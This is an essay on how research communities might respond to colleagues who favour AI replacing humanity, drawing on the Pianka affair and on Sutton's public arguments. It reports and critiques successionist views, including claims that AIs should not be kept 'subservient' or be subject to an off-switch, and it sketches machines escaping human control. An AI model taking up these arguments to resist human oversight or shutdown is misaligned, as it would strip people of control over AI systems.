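# How research communities should respond to members who express support for human replacement

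## What supporting human replacement means, and what a community can do about it

Human replacement means that artificial intelligence, or some other successor, takes humanity's place, whether humans die out or only lose control of the future. Many people in the public debate about advanced AI see this as a danger, but some AI researchers, entrepreneurs and writers think it would be good, or at least acceptable. Journalists and critics call that view successionism and its supporters successionists.

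When a successionist says at dinner, in a talk or in a post under his own name that AI should replace humanity, his colleagues can argue with him or let it pass. His employer, conference organisers, his professional society and the moderators of the forum where he posts have further options. Some institutions have honoured successionists or invited them to speak, while one AI company parted with an engineer after his posts on the subject.

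Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on the AI industry in San Francisco, described such a remark in a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. At a conference workshop, someone told her that everybody there was worrying about what would happen to humans after AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). He was more worried that "the monkeys," meaning humans, would still be running the show. Sun's contacts spoke off the record or under the Chatham House rule, which lets listeners repeat a remark but not say who made it. She therefore withheld his name, so nobody can use her account to act on the remark.

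Where the person spoke matters too. A conference controls its own podium, and an employer controls a good deal of what happens at work. Neither has obvious authority over a dinner conversation or over what a scholar says as a citizen outside teaching and research, which academics call extramural speech.

### Five statements that sound alike

Before anyone responds, they need to know what the speaker meant. It is easy to confuse the following positions in conversation.

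1. Predicting replacement: Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the most likely result of the AI race is that everyone on Earth dies, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.
2. Being willing to accept it: Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, said it "would be OK" if humans really were holding the universe back, according to Frank Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.
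3. Preferring it: Larry Page, co-founder of Google, called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" at a party in 2015, by the physicist Max Tegmark's account.
4. Urging others to bring it about: Hans Moravec, a roboticist, described himself in 1989 as an author who expects humanity's last century and "goes on to suggest how to help the process along", according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*.
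5. Working to bring it about without other people's consent: an employee releases an AI system able to take control after the public has voted to keep humans in charge, a hypothetical close to one in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026).

Mistaking a prediction for support is especially harmful. Soares is warning about human extinction, and so is Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee who puts the chance of extinction through AI within ten years above 10%. A community that treated calm talk of extinction as a sign of bad intent would punish the people trying to prevent it.

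Accepting human replacement differs from preferring it in what the speaker would choose. Sutton's remark is conditional, and a listener could agree with it while thinking the condition false. Page's remark, as Tegmark remembers it, has no condition. Sun applies the phrase "successionist-lite" both to people who are indifferent to whether humans stay in charge and to people who would rather they did not. That is reasonable for a reporter describing a mood, but too imprecise for anyone deciding on a penalty.

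Someone who advocates replacement wants other people to change what they do. Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, argues that the purpose of AI should be to create a "worthy successor", his name for an AI so capable and valuable that one would prefer it, rather than humanity, to determine the future. This is conditional advocacy, because it supports replacement only by an AI that meets that standard.

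Working towards replacement without consent is conduct, so an employer can forbid it whatever the employee believes. But it is hard to say where that conduct begins. Releasing a system in defiance of a vote clearly counts. A successionist doing ordinary, authorised research at a frontier laboratory is also helping to build what he hopes will replace humanity, though most people have not agreed to be replaced. A critic can say that he is already acting on his view, but his employer can hardly call the research sabotage when it assigned him the work and has other staff doing the same work for other reasons.

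Some remarks do not fit neatly under one heading. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took Musk to be saying that digital beings should replace the species, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. The metaphor suggests that humanity would have finished its job, but it does not make clear whether humans would still be around afterwards, or whether Musk was recommending this outcome or consoling himself about one he expects.

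Critics also attribute the view to people who have never voiced it but hold a theory that seems to imply it. AI Frontiers' essay discusses total utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. If AIs could feel, and could turn a given amount of energy into more pleasure than humans can, the doctrine would seem to favour giving them everything. The essay calls the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies an insider threat, but concedes that perhaps none of the employees it names would endorse human extinction. People can hold a moral theory and reject one of its conclusions, or amend the theory when they meet the conclusion. If a community penalised people for a conclusion it inferred from their theory, it could punish people who reject that conclusion.

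### Dying out, killing and losing control

A person can welcome the end of the human species without welcoming anyone's death. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks coming into existence is always a harm, distinguishes "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, from "killing-extinction", and accepts only the first. Some successionists make a similar distinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes some as explicitly opposed to human torment and destruction but open to a future in which digital species have replaced humanity as it is now.

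Gradual succession can still be involuntary, however. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a slow route in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. Companies automate one industry after another until the economy can sustain itself without people, and humanity then dies off. Critch expects between 1% and 10% of humans to tolerate this willingly and to gain power as it proceeds, until they too die. He calls their attitude successionism. Nobody in his scenario orders a massacre, but at least 90% of humanity never agrees to what happens. So a speaker who says he only wants a gradual transition has not addressed whether people would consent to it.

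Human replacement can also mean that humans survive but lose control. The man at Sun's workshop was talking about who runs governments and companies, and in her account he did not wish anyone dead. Another of her contacts imagined future people in virtual-reality headsets, contented but without any leverage over society. He told her he was more interested in what AIs would do with one another in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. According to AI Frontiers' summary of their paper, the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans receive 0.01%. Humans would survive under that arrangement but would no longer shape much of the future.

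Critch distinguishes two routes to human extinction. One is loss of control, in which machines may escape human control against everyone's wishes, and the other is successionism, in which part of humanity may let them take over the economy. He thinks loss of control would be the more likely explanation if all humans were dead by 2035, because successionism would take longer. A community that worries only about what its successionist members might bring about is therefore considering only part of the danger. Proposals to let AI take over important decisions are also disputed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has spoken against any "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

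A colleague who says he opposes extinction still needs to be asked whose extinction he means. AI Frontiers' essay reports that the Future of Humanity Institute, the research centre that Bostrom led until it closed, sometimes separated "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including AI, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. A future where humans have vanished and happy AIs fill the cosmos would realize the hx-risk but hardly any of the x-risk. A colleague who says he works to reduce existential risk may mean either, and may not have noticed that his listeners assume he means the risk to humans.

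### Successors made from humans and successors built from scratch

Émile Torres, a philosopher and long-standing critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, thinks the word "successionism" is misleading. Sigal Samuel, writing in Vox, defines AI successionists as people who see AI as humanity's "rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it even if that meant human extinction. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that this definition covers only one branch of a wider movement. People in that branch want autonomous machines, built from scratch, to displace humanity much as an invasive species displaces an island's animals. Torres says far more people in Silicon Valley want the successors to be transformed humans, who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Torres calls both branches pro-extinctionist because both would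 replace biological humanity, and expects them to quarrel in public over which kind of replacement is better.

This is a critic's classification, and it is broad. Torres's examples of pro-extinctionists who are not successionists include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that people must merge with machines to survive. Torres also includes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital copies of human minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out, and that one can in theory want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary humans, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres counts such people anyway, arguing that coexistence would not last because superior beings would have no reason to keep a useless species that uses up resources. That forecast may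 be right, but as in the argument about utilitarians, the critic works out where a view leads and then attributes support for that outcome to the person who holds the view.

The distinction still matters because it bears on consent. If uploading ever worked, people could choose it for themselves and leave their neighbours as they were, at least at first. No existing person would live on as a successor built from scratch. The choice of label also affects how many people a community's rule would cover. A rule against successionism in Samuel's sense might cover Faggella, while a rule against pro-extinctionism in Torres's sense would cover the chief executives of two leading AI companies, who are among the people with the power to apply such a rule.

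### The responses, and who controls them

A research community cannot act as a single body. Particular people control each response, and most of them control only one or two. The table lists the responses from mildest to most severe. Below, "sanction" means any penalty that a community imposes for a statement, from a refused invitation to dismissal.

| Response | What it involves | Who controls it |
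|---|---|---|
| Argument | Answering the claim, in person or in print | Any colleague; editors and forum moderators decide whether the exchange continues |
| Public criticism | Condemning the view and naming its holder | Any colleague; employers, universities and societies when they issue official statements |
| Withheld honours | No prize, fellowship or honorary degree | Professional societies, prize committees, universities |
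| Role-based restriction | Keeping the person out of particular duties because of a stated aim, while leaving them free to speak and publish | Employers and universities; conferences and societies for their own offices; funders through the terms of a grant |
| Refusal of a platform or money | Declining or withdrawing an invitation, removing a post, refusing a grant | Conference organisers, host universities, forum moderators, funders |
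| Dismissal or expulsion | Loss of a job, a membership or an account | Employers and universities; societies; forum moderators |

The order is only rough. A ban from a forum is a form of expulsion, but it harms most people less than being refused a grant that would have paid their salary. A restriction on duties is mild for a professor who can teach another course, but close to dismissal for an engineer whose whole job is training frontier models. Timing also affects severity. Usually nobody finds out when organisers never invite someone, but withdrawing an invitation because of the speaker's views is a more conspicuous form of no-platforming and can start a public dispute.

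Employers and professional bodies can also address different concerns. Only an employer can take away a person's access to model weights or training runs, and so do much about the fear that he will act on his view. A conference or professional society can affect little beyond how respectable the view looks. Refusing Sutton a prize, for example, would not make any AI system safer. Moving an unknown engineer off a sensitive project might, but the public would learn nothing from it about what the field stands for.

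Some critics would have the government intervene. AI Frontiers' essay suggests that the US government might block utilitarians' influence inside AI companies once AI can do more of its own research and the companies depend less on individual talent. This would go much further than a role-based restriction as the table defines it, because it would be based on a person's moral theory rather than a stated aim, and it would take the decision away from their employer and peers.

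### How common the view is

Most of the evidence is impressions from people close to the industry. Jaron Lanier, a founder of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, told the Wall Street Journal that many AI researchers regard a preference for people over AI as a kind of mind virus. He said that few believe humans should get out of the way, but that those who do are "positioned in stations of great influence". Landymore quotes the remark from an essay by David A. Price, who calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics". Lanier has known these circles for decades, which gives his testimony some weight, but he offered no count and opposes the view he was describing.

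The psychologist Geoffrey Miller went further in 2023, writing that a "significant minority" of AI researchers see human extinction in favour of AI as a benefit. He gave no figure, and he wanted the public to hear about this so that it would provoke a moral backlash against AI. "AI researchers" is also a broad category. People who prove theorems about decision processes publish at the same conferences as people who build large models, and many of them may have no opinion on the matter.

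Sun's reporting is more recent and more cautious. She has had long off-the-record conversations with researchers at the frontier laboratories, and she told Qureshi that fairly prominent people had expressed indifference to human control or a preference for AI control. She did not think such views were common in the laboratories, let alone held by a majority. She worries, much as Lanier does, that a few influential people who do not agree that humans should stay in charge can make safety policy harder to pass.

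Critch estimates, according to an AI Frontiers essay, that about 5% of AI professionals would let humanity go extinct because they think AI will be fitter to survive, and that about 10% are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. The essay gives no method for either figure. Critch also expects 1% to 10% of all humans to tolerate replacement, but that is a separate estimate about a different population and a future process.

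AI Impacts has surveyed published machine learning researchers on related questions. One survey asked them to divide their probability among five outcomes of advanced AI, from "extremely good", with growth in human flourishing as the example, to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The median respondent put 5% on the worst outcome, according to *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). A successionist would dispute that human extinction is necessarily bad, so a respondent who expected AI to replace humanity and welcomed it would have had to choose whether to answer by the label or by the example. A later survey, in 2023, put several differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes to 2,778 respondents. The median answers were 5%, except for one of 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. These figures are estimates of how likely extinction is and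 don't measure how many respondents would object to it.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closer to measuring values. It asked more than 500 AI researchers what contributes to a being's claim to moral consideration, and whether developers should try to build AI with experiences of its own or avoid building it. A researcher could favour building such systems and treating them well without wanting them to replace anyone. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 48.5% expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity and 9.7% expected an extremely negative one. Those answers also don't show what the respondents would think of a good future without humanity.

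No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers directly whether they would welcome or accept human replacement, so every figure cited is an impression. If Lanier is right, the issue concerns a handful of well-placed people, and the important question is whom institutions honour and put in charge. If Critch's higher figure is right, a department of fifty would contain about five people comfortable with extinction on moral grounds alone, and any policy of excluding them would mean asking many colleagues about their philosophy.

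Sanctions make it harder to find out how many people support human replacement. AI Frontiers' essay suggests that supporters keep quiet because companies worried about publicity may cut ties with employees who voice the view. If so, public statements understate how many people hold it, and stricter penalties would widen the gap. An anonymous survey could partly solve this problem if it had separate questions about expecting replacement, accepting it, preferring it and wanting others to help bring it about. A sample the size of Cybernews' would be too small, since 5% of 103 people is about five, compared with nearly 140 in a sample as large as AI Impacts'.

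## Eric Pianka and the Texas Academy of Science, 2006

In March 2006 the Texas Academy of Science, which promotes research at the state's colleges and universities, gave an award to Eric Pianka, an ecologist at the University of Texas at Austin who studied desert lizards. Within a month a member of the Academy had accused him of advocating the death of 90% of humanity. Pianka was not a successionist, because he had no successor in mind and expected some humans to survive. But the Academy and the university had to decide how to respond, and they had much the same options that AI institutions have now.

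### The award and the speech

David Marsh, the Academy's president, explained how it chose its Distinguished Texas Scientist in a statement that the blog The Panda's Thumb reproduced as *Texas Academy of Science statement on Pianka* (2006). Members nominate candidates, and a committee of fellows ranks them by their credentials and contributions to science. The winner receives a plaque and travel expenses, and gives a talk on a subject of their choice.

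Pianka gave his talk on 3 March in Beaumont, Texas. He argued that humans were wiping out other species, had outgrown the planet's resources and would soon suffer a collapse. By his own account in *The Controversy over Pianka's Speech*, he told the audience that if people would not control their numbers, microbes would do it for them. He dismissed HIV as too slow and suggested that something as fast as Ebola might be humanity's fate. Several hundred people gave him a standing ovation.

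Forrest Mims, a science writer who chaired the Academy's environmental science section, took notes instead. On 31 March he published *Meeting Doctor Doom* in *The Citizen Scientist*, an online magazine he edited. In it, he wrote that Pianka had "enthusiastically advocated" wiping out 90% of humanity with airborne Ebola. He also filed two petitions against Pianka with the Academy.

### How the accusation spread

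Mims lived in Seguin, a small town whose newspaper, the *Gazette-Enterprise*, ran its own story on 2 April. The reporter had interviewed Mims and heard Pianka give the same talk at St. Edward's University in Austin two days before. A Circle of Quiet's *Troubling reading* (2006), a blog post, reproduces the story's opening, which attributes to a professor the view that the Earth would be "better off" if 90% of humanity died. According to The Panda's Thumb's *The Seguin Gazette-Enterprise and Misrepresentation of Pianka* (2006), the Drudge Report, a news site with a national readership, picked up the story.

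William Dembski, a prominent advocate of intelligent design (the claim that living things show signs of a designer), asked on his blog whether the authorities could charge Pianka with terrorism. He also contacted the Department of Homeland Security. The governor's press secretary called Pianka's views "abhorrent" and compared them to the Third Reich. *Wingnuts in full, abject retreat on Pianka* (2006), a post on The Panda's Thumb, collects these reactions. The Panda's Thumb is a blog that defends the teaching of evolution. It openly sided with Pianka but quotes his critics at length.

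Pianka says he received thousands of hateful emails and several death threats, and that the FBI interviewed him. Members of the Academy also received threats, and a writer at Daily Kos warned the senders that the emails were going to the authorities. A biology student who had praised the speech on her personal blog was treated worst relative to what she had done. After critics publicised her post, strangers told her she should be among the first to die, and one recommended suicide by Ebola. She deleted the blog.

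On 8 April, in *A Promise*, MikeGene (2006) withdrew what he and his colleagues at an intelligent-design blog had written about Pianka's "glee" at mass death. He said they should have demanded much stronger evidence for such a serious charge. By then, the *Gazette-Enterprise* articles were no longer at their original web addresses.

### Predicting a pandemic or wishing for one

Pianka's opponents had obtained a recording of the Beaumont speech and published a partial transcript, which Daily Kos reposted. Readers can check some of what Mims reported against the transcript.

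| Subject | Mims's account | Transcript at Daily Kos |
|---|---|---|
| Oil running out | The crisis may require "eliminating" two-thirds of the world's population | "we might have to cut back to, say, two billion" |
| China's population policy | Pianka "spoke glowingly of the police state" | China succeeded only because a police state could force people to stop reproducing |
| Sterilising everyone | Pianka proposed it with a "note of glee" | He proposed it, with an antidote for anyone willing to work for it, and the audience laughed |
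| Ebola | Pianka's "favorite candidate" for killing 90% of people | Only the last words of the passage survive |

Mims reported Pianka's topics accurately and several of his phrases nearly word for word. The words that make Pianka sound murderous, such as "eliminating" and "favorite candidate", are Mims's paraphrase. But the transcript begins just as the Ebola passage ends, so it cannot be used to refute Mims's account of that passage.

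The St. Edward's version, which the *Gazette-Enterprise* published on 6 April, fills much of the gap, though it records a different occasion. Pianka said it was only a matter of time before a deadly strain of Ebola became airborne, and that every survivor would have to bury nine people, though he doubted that Ebola would be the disease responsible. He also told his listeners to pack a canvas tarp and some sharp knives, advice that fits a warning. Later in the talk, however, he said that the world would be "much better" once only 10 or 20 percent of humanity remained. He stood by this judgement, repeating it in *The Vanishing Book of Life on Earth*, his own edited text of the talk, and adding that things will improve for other species as they get worse for humans.

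Pianka's remarks about disease were predictions, one of the five kinds of statement. His remark about the 10 or 20 percent expressed a preference for a smaller population, not for the deaths that might produce one. He also openly advocated some measures, including higher taxes on people who have children. Fewer births and more deaths are very different morally, as are Benatar's two kinds of extinction, and Pianka urged only fewer births. In a University of Texas at Austin press release, *Eric Pianka named 2006 Distinguished Scientist by Texas Academy of Science* (2006), he said he meant no "ill will toward humanity".

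It is harder to tell whether Pianka meant the sterilisation proposal seriously. He later said he had been joking about something impossible, and the laughter in the recording supports this. But he had introduced the idea as "theoretically possible", and he also posted it on his website as *Johnny Anti-Appleseed*. If he meant it, he was advocating something that would be done to everyone without their consent.

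People who attended the talk disagreed about what Pianka wanted. Mims told the Associated Press, "He wishes for it. He hopes for it," in a report that The EDU Ledger ran as *Univ. of Texas Professor Criticized Over Comments About Pandemic*. The student blogger, who admired Pianka, also thought he was "basically advocating" the death of all but 10% of people. But John Hanson, a biology instructor at Texas Tech University, told Capriccioso (2006) in *‘Dr. Doom’ Under Siege* that he heard only a talk about human effects on the environment. The newspaper story had quoted Pianka as saying "We're looking forward to a huge collapse", which could mean either that he expected one or that he was eager for it.

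The obvious remedy was to ask Pianka, but none of the questioners in the partial transcript did. According to The Panda's Thumb, the *Gazette-Enterprise* reporter did ask, and recorded the answer "I don't advocate killing people", but left it out of her story. On this evidence, Pianka never urged anyone to cause an epidemic, so Mims's central charge was wrong. Mims was more accurate in thinking that Pianka would see some good in the result of one.

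### What the Academy and the university did

The Academy let the award stand. In his statement of 4 April, Marsh wrote that the Academy "neither condones nor vilifies" what Pianka had said. He promised that it would never restrict a speaker's subject and that future programmes would carry a disclaimer that speakers' views were their own.

But Marsh took Pianka's side on what he had meant, writing that others had "severely misconstrued" many of the remarks and that Pianka had merely applied accepted principles of animal population dynamics to humans. That understates what Pianka said, because an ecologist can use population dynamics to predict that a crash is likely, but not to show that the world will be better afterwards. Another defence of Pianka, The Austringer's *“Mr. Hyperbole” Meets “Dr. Doom”* (2006), acknowledges more openly that he taught students both that airborne Ebola might cut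 the population to a tenth and that, ecologically speaking, this would not be a bad thing.

The University of Texas took no action either. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that Pianka had a First Amendment right to his point of view, and that faculty members who voiced such opinions spoke for themselves. The next day the university issued its press release celebrating the award.

Critics wanted at least a public rebuke. One blogger pointed out that scientists had readily signed statements distancing themselves from colleagues who supported intelligent design. He argued that the public could assume they shared Pianka's views if they signed no such statement about him. Glenn McGee, who edited a bioethics journal, worried that people would start to wonder whether every scientist concerned about the Earth's ecology was secretly planning a holocaust. Shawn Carlson, who founded the society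 behind Mims's magazine, accepted Mims's account of the speech but conceded that Pianka had "stopped short of calling for terrorist action". Carlson still asked what duty academic institutions have in such a case, in an editorial that a blog reposted as Rhettorical's *Scientist(s) Support Genocide of the Human Race* (2006).

Kathryn Perez, a biologist who had attended the speech, organised a petition against Mims, Pianka's accuser, and thought the Academy should consider sanctioning him. Mims told her to stop and claimed she was defaming him, according to The Panda's Thumb's *Mims Dishing It Out Fine; Taking It Badly* (2006).

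The affair did not visibly damage Pianka's standing among ecologists. In 2015 he won the Ecological Society of America's highest honour, the Eminent Ecologist Award, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *History of UT Herpetology, Part 3*.

### Academic freedom and fitness for the post

American universities usually judge such cases by the principles of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). Its 1940 statement on academic freedom holds that professors who speak as citizens should be free from censorship or discipline by their institution, but should be accurate, show restraint and make clear that they are not speaking for the university. Under a 1964 AAUP statement, a university may not dismiss a professor for an opinion he expresses as a citizen unless it clearly demonstrates that he is unfit for his position. The AAUP adds that such opinions rarely bear on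 fitness, and that the university should weigh the professor's whole record as a teacher and scholar.

Under this test, an opinion counts against someone only if it casts doubt on their ability to do the job, however repugnant it is. A newspaper article insisting that the Earth is flat gives a university much more reason to doubt the competence of a geologist who wrote it than that of a French teacher who did. Mims had faced a similar judgement himself. According to the editor's note introducing Caplan's *Letters*, *Scientific American* withdrew his assignment to write its column for amateur scientists after its editors learned that he did not believe in evolution. Mims alleged religious discrimination, which the magazine denied. A magazine does not owe its columnists academic freedom, but one can still ask whether his view of evolution made him worse at describing home experiments.

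Pianka's speech may not have been extramural. He was talking about ecology to a scientific society, which is close to ordinary professional work, and other scholars may properly judge the quality of that work. James Pitts, a physicist among his critics, objected that Pianka had gone beyond his expertise, since biology cannot show that a smaller population would be good. Pitts may be right, but his objection does not strengthen the case for disciplining Pianka. If the value judgement lay outside Pianka's field, he made it as a citizen, and the AAUP's test for extramural speech applies.

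Pianka passes that test easily. His job was to teach ecology and study lizards, and his wish for a smaller human population did not make him worse at either. Mims cited a student who had complained in 2004 about Pianka "preaching" that 90% of people should die of Ebola. A head of department might reasonably have raised that complaint with him, but Mims acknowledged that most student reviews were favourable. Mims also worried that a devoted former student might one day gain access to deadly viruses. The sensible protection against that is to control access to the viruses, which a university can do without dismissing Pianka.

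American law protected Pianka as well. A public university is part of the state, so the First Amendment limits what speech it may punish. Under the Supreme Court's 1968 decision in *Pickering v. Board of Education*, a public employer must weigh an employee's interest in speaking as a citizen on matters of public concern against its own interest in running its services efficiently. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos*, decided less than two months after the furore, the court withheld this protection from statements that employees make as part of their official duties, but left open whether that exception covers teaching and scholarship. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) bars criminal punishment even for advocating violence, unless the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Even if Pianka's lecture had fitted Mims's description exactly, it would probably have been lawful.

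Students at a public university have First Amendment rights too. The free-speech group FIRE reports in *University of Texas at Austin* that it reminded the same university of this in 2025, when members of the public wanted it to punish students for comments about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. But the First Amendment does not bind private employers, and most leading AI developers are private companies.

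### Peter Singer's cancelled lectures

The philosopher Peter Singer had a different experience in Germany in 1989. He had argued that parents should sometimes be allowed to end the life of a severely disabled newborn. Organisers had invited him to speak at a symposium in Marburg and at the University of Dortmund. Disability groups and other protesters objected, and his argument reminded many of them of the Nazi killing of disabled people. The symposium's organisers withdrew his invitation and then cancelled the event, and the Dortmund lecture did not take place either. When he spoke in Saarbrücken, part of the audience tried to drown him out until his host invited the protesters to explain their objections. After that, a discussion was possible.

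No academic body had examined Singer's arguments or found him unfit to teach. His lectures did not go ahead because of what might happen if he spoke, so the outcome depended on how much disruption his opponents could threaten. In Texas, the threats came after Pianka's speech, and neither the Academy nor the university gave in to them.

### What carries over to AI

A professional society that honours a successionist can, like the Academy, choose winners for their scientific work and state publicly that the award does not endorse their opinions. It should avoid Marsh's mistake of explaining away what the winner said. Colleagues who hear an alarming remark can ask the speaker whether he wants what he predicts, and record the answer. Anyone who publicises the remark should expect some strangers to respond with threats, and should be especially reluctant to name junior people who only expressed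 agreement.

The judgement that Pianka was fit for his post applies less well to AI developers. His opinion about population did not change the odds of an epidemic, and he had no control over any virus. An AI developer who favours human replacement may be building the systems that would replace people, so his opinion can bear directly on whether he should do that job.

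## Richard Sutton: honours, invited talks and professional codes

Richard Sutton has publicly suggested since at least 2015 that it might not be so bad if AI took humanity's place, and his colleagues have kept honouring him and inviting him to speak. He helped found modern reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, and he co-wrote a widely used textbook on it. In March 2025 he and Andrew Barto won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Unlike Pianka, Sutton has a particular successor to humanity in mind, and he works on the methods he expects to produce it.

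### Moravec's books and Page's quarrel with Musk

The view is older than Sutton's talks. Hans Moravec, the roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set it out in *Mind Children* (1988). organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s* reproduces a passage about a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec returned to the subject a decade later in *Robot*. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he predicted that robots would match human intelligence in less than fifty years and could then displace people from existence. This did not alarm him much, because he thought of the machines as humanity's children, "ourselves in more potent form". He thought people could first arrange a comfortable retirement by building "tame" superintelligences to look after them for a while, but that the future would belong to the "wild" ones, which humans did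 not constrain.

He was just as open with journalists. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University has excerpted, he told Charles Platt that people have Stone Age brains, suited to villages of up to 200 relatives and friends. He said one remedy was to build robot children better suited to modern conditions.

Some of Moravec's peers were appalled. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" about Moravec's ideas in a long essay for the *New York Review of Books*. But Moravec stayed at Carnegie Mellon, and publications including *Nature* and the *New York Times* reviewed *Robot*.

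By 2015 the argument had reached people with the money to act on it. Larry Page made his remark about digital life at Elon Musk's birthday party that year, while arguing with Musk, who worried about what would happen to humans. In the version Truthdig quotes, Page accused Musk of "speciesism", which he explained as treating life forms as inferior merely because they are made of silicon and not carbon.

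Nobody has published a recording of this exchange. Tegmark describes it in his book *Life 3.0*, Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson tells a similar story, and Musk has repeated the charge of speciesism in interviews. Page does not appear to have given his own account in public. Landymore dates the conversation to 2015, but Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* dates it to 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out. The accounts agree on the substance, which is good evidence that the two men quarrelled about this. It is much weaker evidence of Page's exact words, which would matter to anyone who wanted to hold him to them.

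### Sutton's argument, step by step

Sutton's position is far better documented, because he has explained it on stage and on camera. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
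3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will pass either to AI or to AI-augmented humans. His whole argument is prediction, the first of the five kinds of statement. Patel accepted all four steps of it, though he does not share Sutton's cheerfulness, and many people who work to prevent human extinction could accept them too.

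The argument has gaps, however. Governments can agree on one prohibition without agreeing on how the world should be run, so the first step does not rule out a treaty that stops the third. The fourth step is a generalisation with obvious exceptions, since the cleverest people do not usually run countries. Sutton calls the outcome inevitable, which matters later in his argument because there is little point in resisting something that will happen anyway.

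In July 2023 Sutton gave a talk called *AI succession* at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023), a paper by Peter Park and Tegmark, he told the audience that people should not fear or resist succession. "We should embrace it and prepare for it," he said, and he asked why anyone would want more intelligent beings "kept subservient to us". This is a mild form of the fourth kind of statement, urging others to help bring replacement about. Sutton did not ask anyone to dismantle a safeguard, but listeners who agreed that AI should not be subservient would have less reason to build safeguards.

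Park and Tegmark also attribute to Sutton the harsher statements that AIs would "displace us from existence" and that people should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Both appear almost word for word in Moravec's summary of *Robot*, so Sutton was probably quoting Moravec. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) and Truthdig also print the first phrase as Sutton's own. He may well agree with it, since people often quote what they endorse. Still, a critic would be most likely to quote these words in a complaint, and anyone drafting one should check the recording first.

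Sutton welcomes succession because he doesn't think humans have a special claim on the future. In 2025, David A. Price of the *Wall Street Journal* asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied with his conditional "would be OK", an example of the second kind of statement. He also told Price that there is nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct eventually. He had been less guarded in a 2015 talk, when he asked his audience to suppose that everything failed and AI killed everyone, and then asked whether it was so bad that humans were not the final form of intelligent life. He later told Jacobin that biological extinction was "not the point", because human understanding and consciousness could continue "without meat humans".

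With Patel he went beyond acceptance and expressed a preference, the third kind of statement. He described the history of the universe as a series of great stages, from dust and stars through planets and life to designed beings, and said people should be "proud" of starting the latest one. He reasoned that people can make children without understanding how intelligence works, but designers understand what they make and can therefore improve it. This reason fits today's AI badly, because developers train large neural networks without knowing in detail how they reach their answers. Patel objected that power might pass very quickly to "entities we don't fully understand".

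Sutton often compares AIs to children. He asked Price whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. In the interview with Patel, he said people could choose whether to see AIs as offspring or to be horrified by them. Patel replied that kinship offers little reassurance, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. He added that parents try to give their children good values even when they cannot control what the children do, and suggested doing the same for AI. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values that everyone could agree on.

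The comparison with children does not by itself express support for any kind of human replacement. Someone could believe that AIs deserve freedom and also want humans to flourish alongside them for ever. Sutton made this more modest case at a University of Toronto conference in 2023. According to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that it would be wrong to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and that some might be more like citizens than tools, though he excluded systems such as self-driving vehicles. But he also said at the conference that AIs might become humanity's successors and that people should not resist their rise.

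The fifth kind of statement, about working towards replacement without other people's consent, is the one Sutton rejects. Near the end of the conversation with Patel, he said that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people" and called this a very important point. This view is difficult to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people cannot volunteer for something that will happen whether or not they agree. Sutton pointed out that most people have no influence over atom bombs or nation states either. That is true, but it doesn't show that AI developers are entitled to give people even less say than they have now.

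At the 2025 Inclusion Conference in Shanghai, Sutton said that fear of AI was "exaggerated" and that people and organisations who benefit from it were stoking it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). In *The future of AI* (2026), the abstract of a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, he recommended decentralised cooperation over "centralized control based on fear/safety". Many people who would hate to see humanity replaced also oppose central control of AI, so a community that penalised him for this part of his argument would be taking sides in an ordinary policy debate.

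### Awards, invitations and replies

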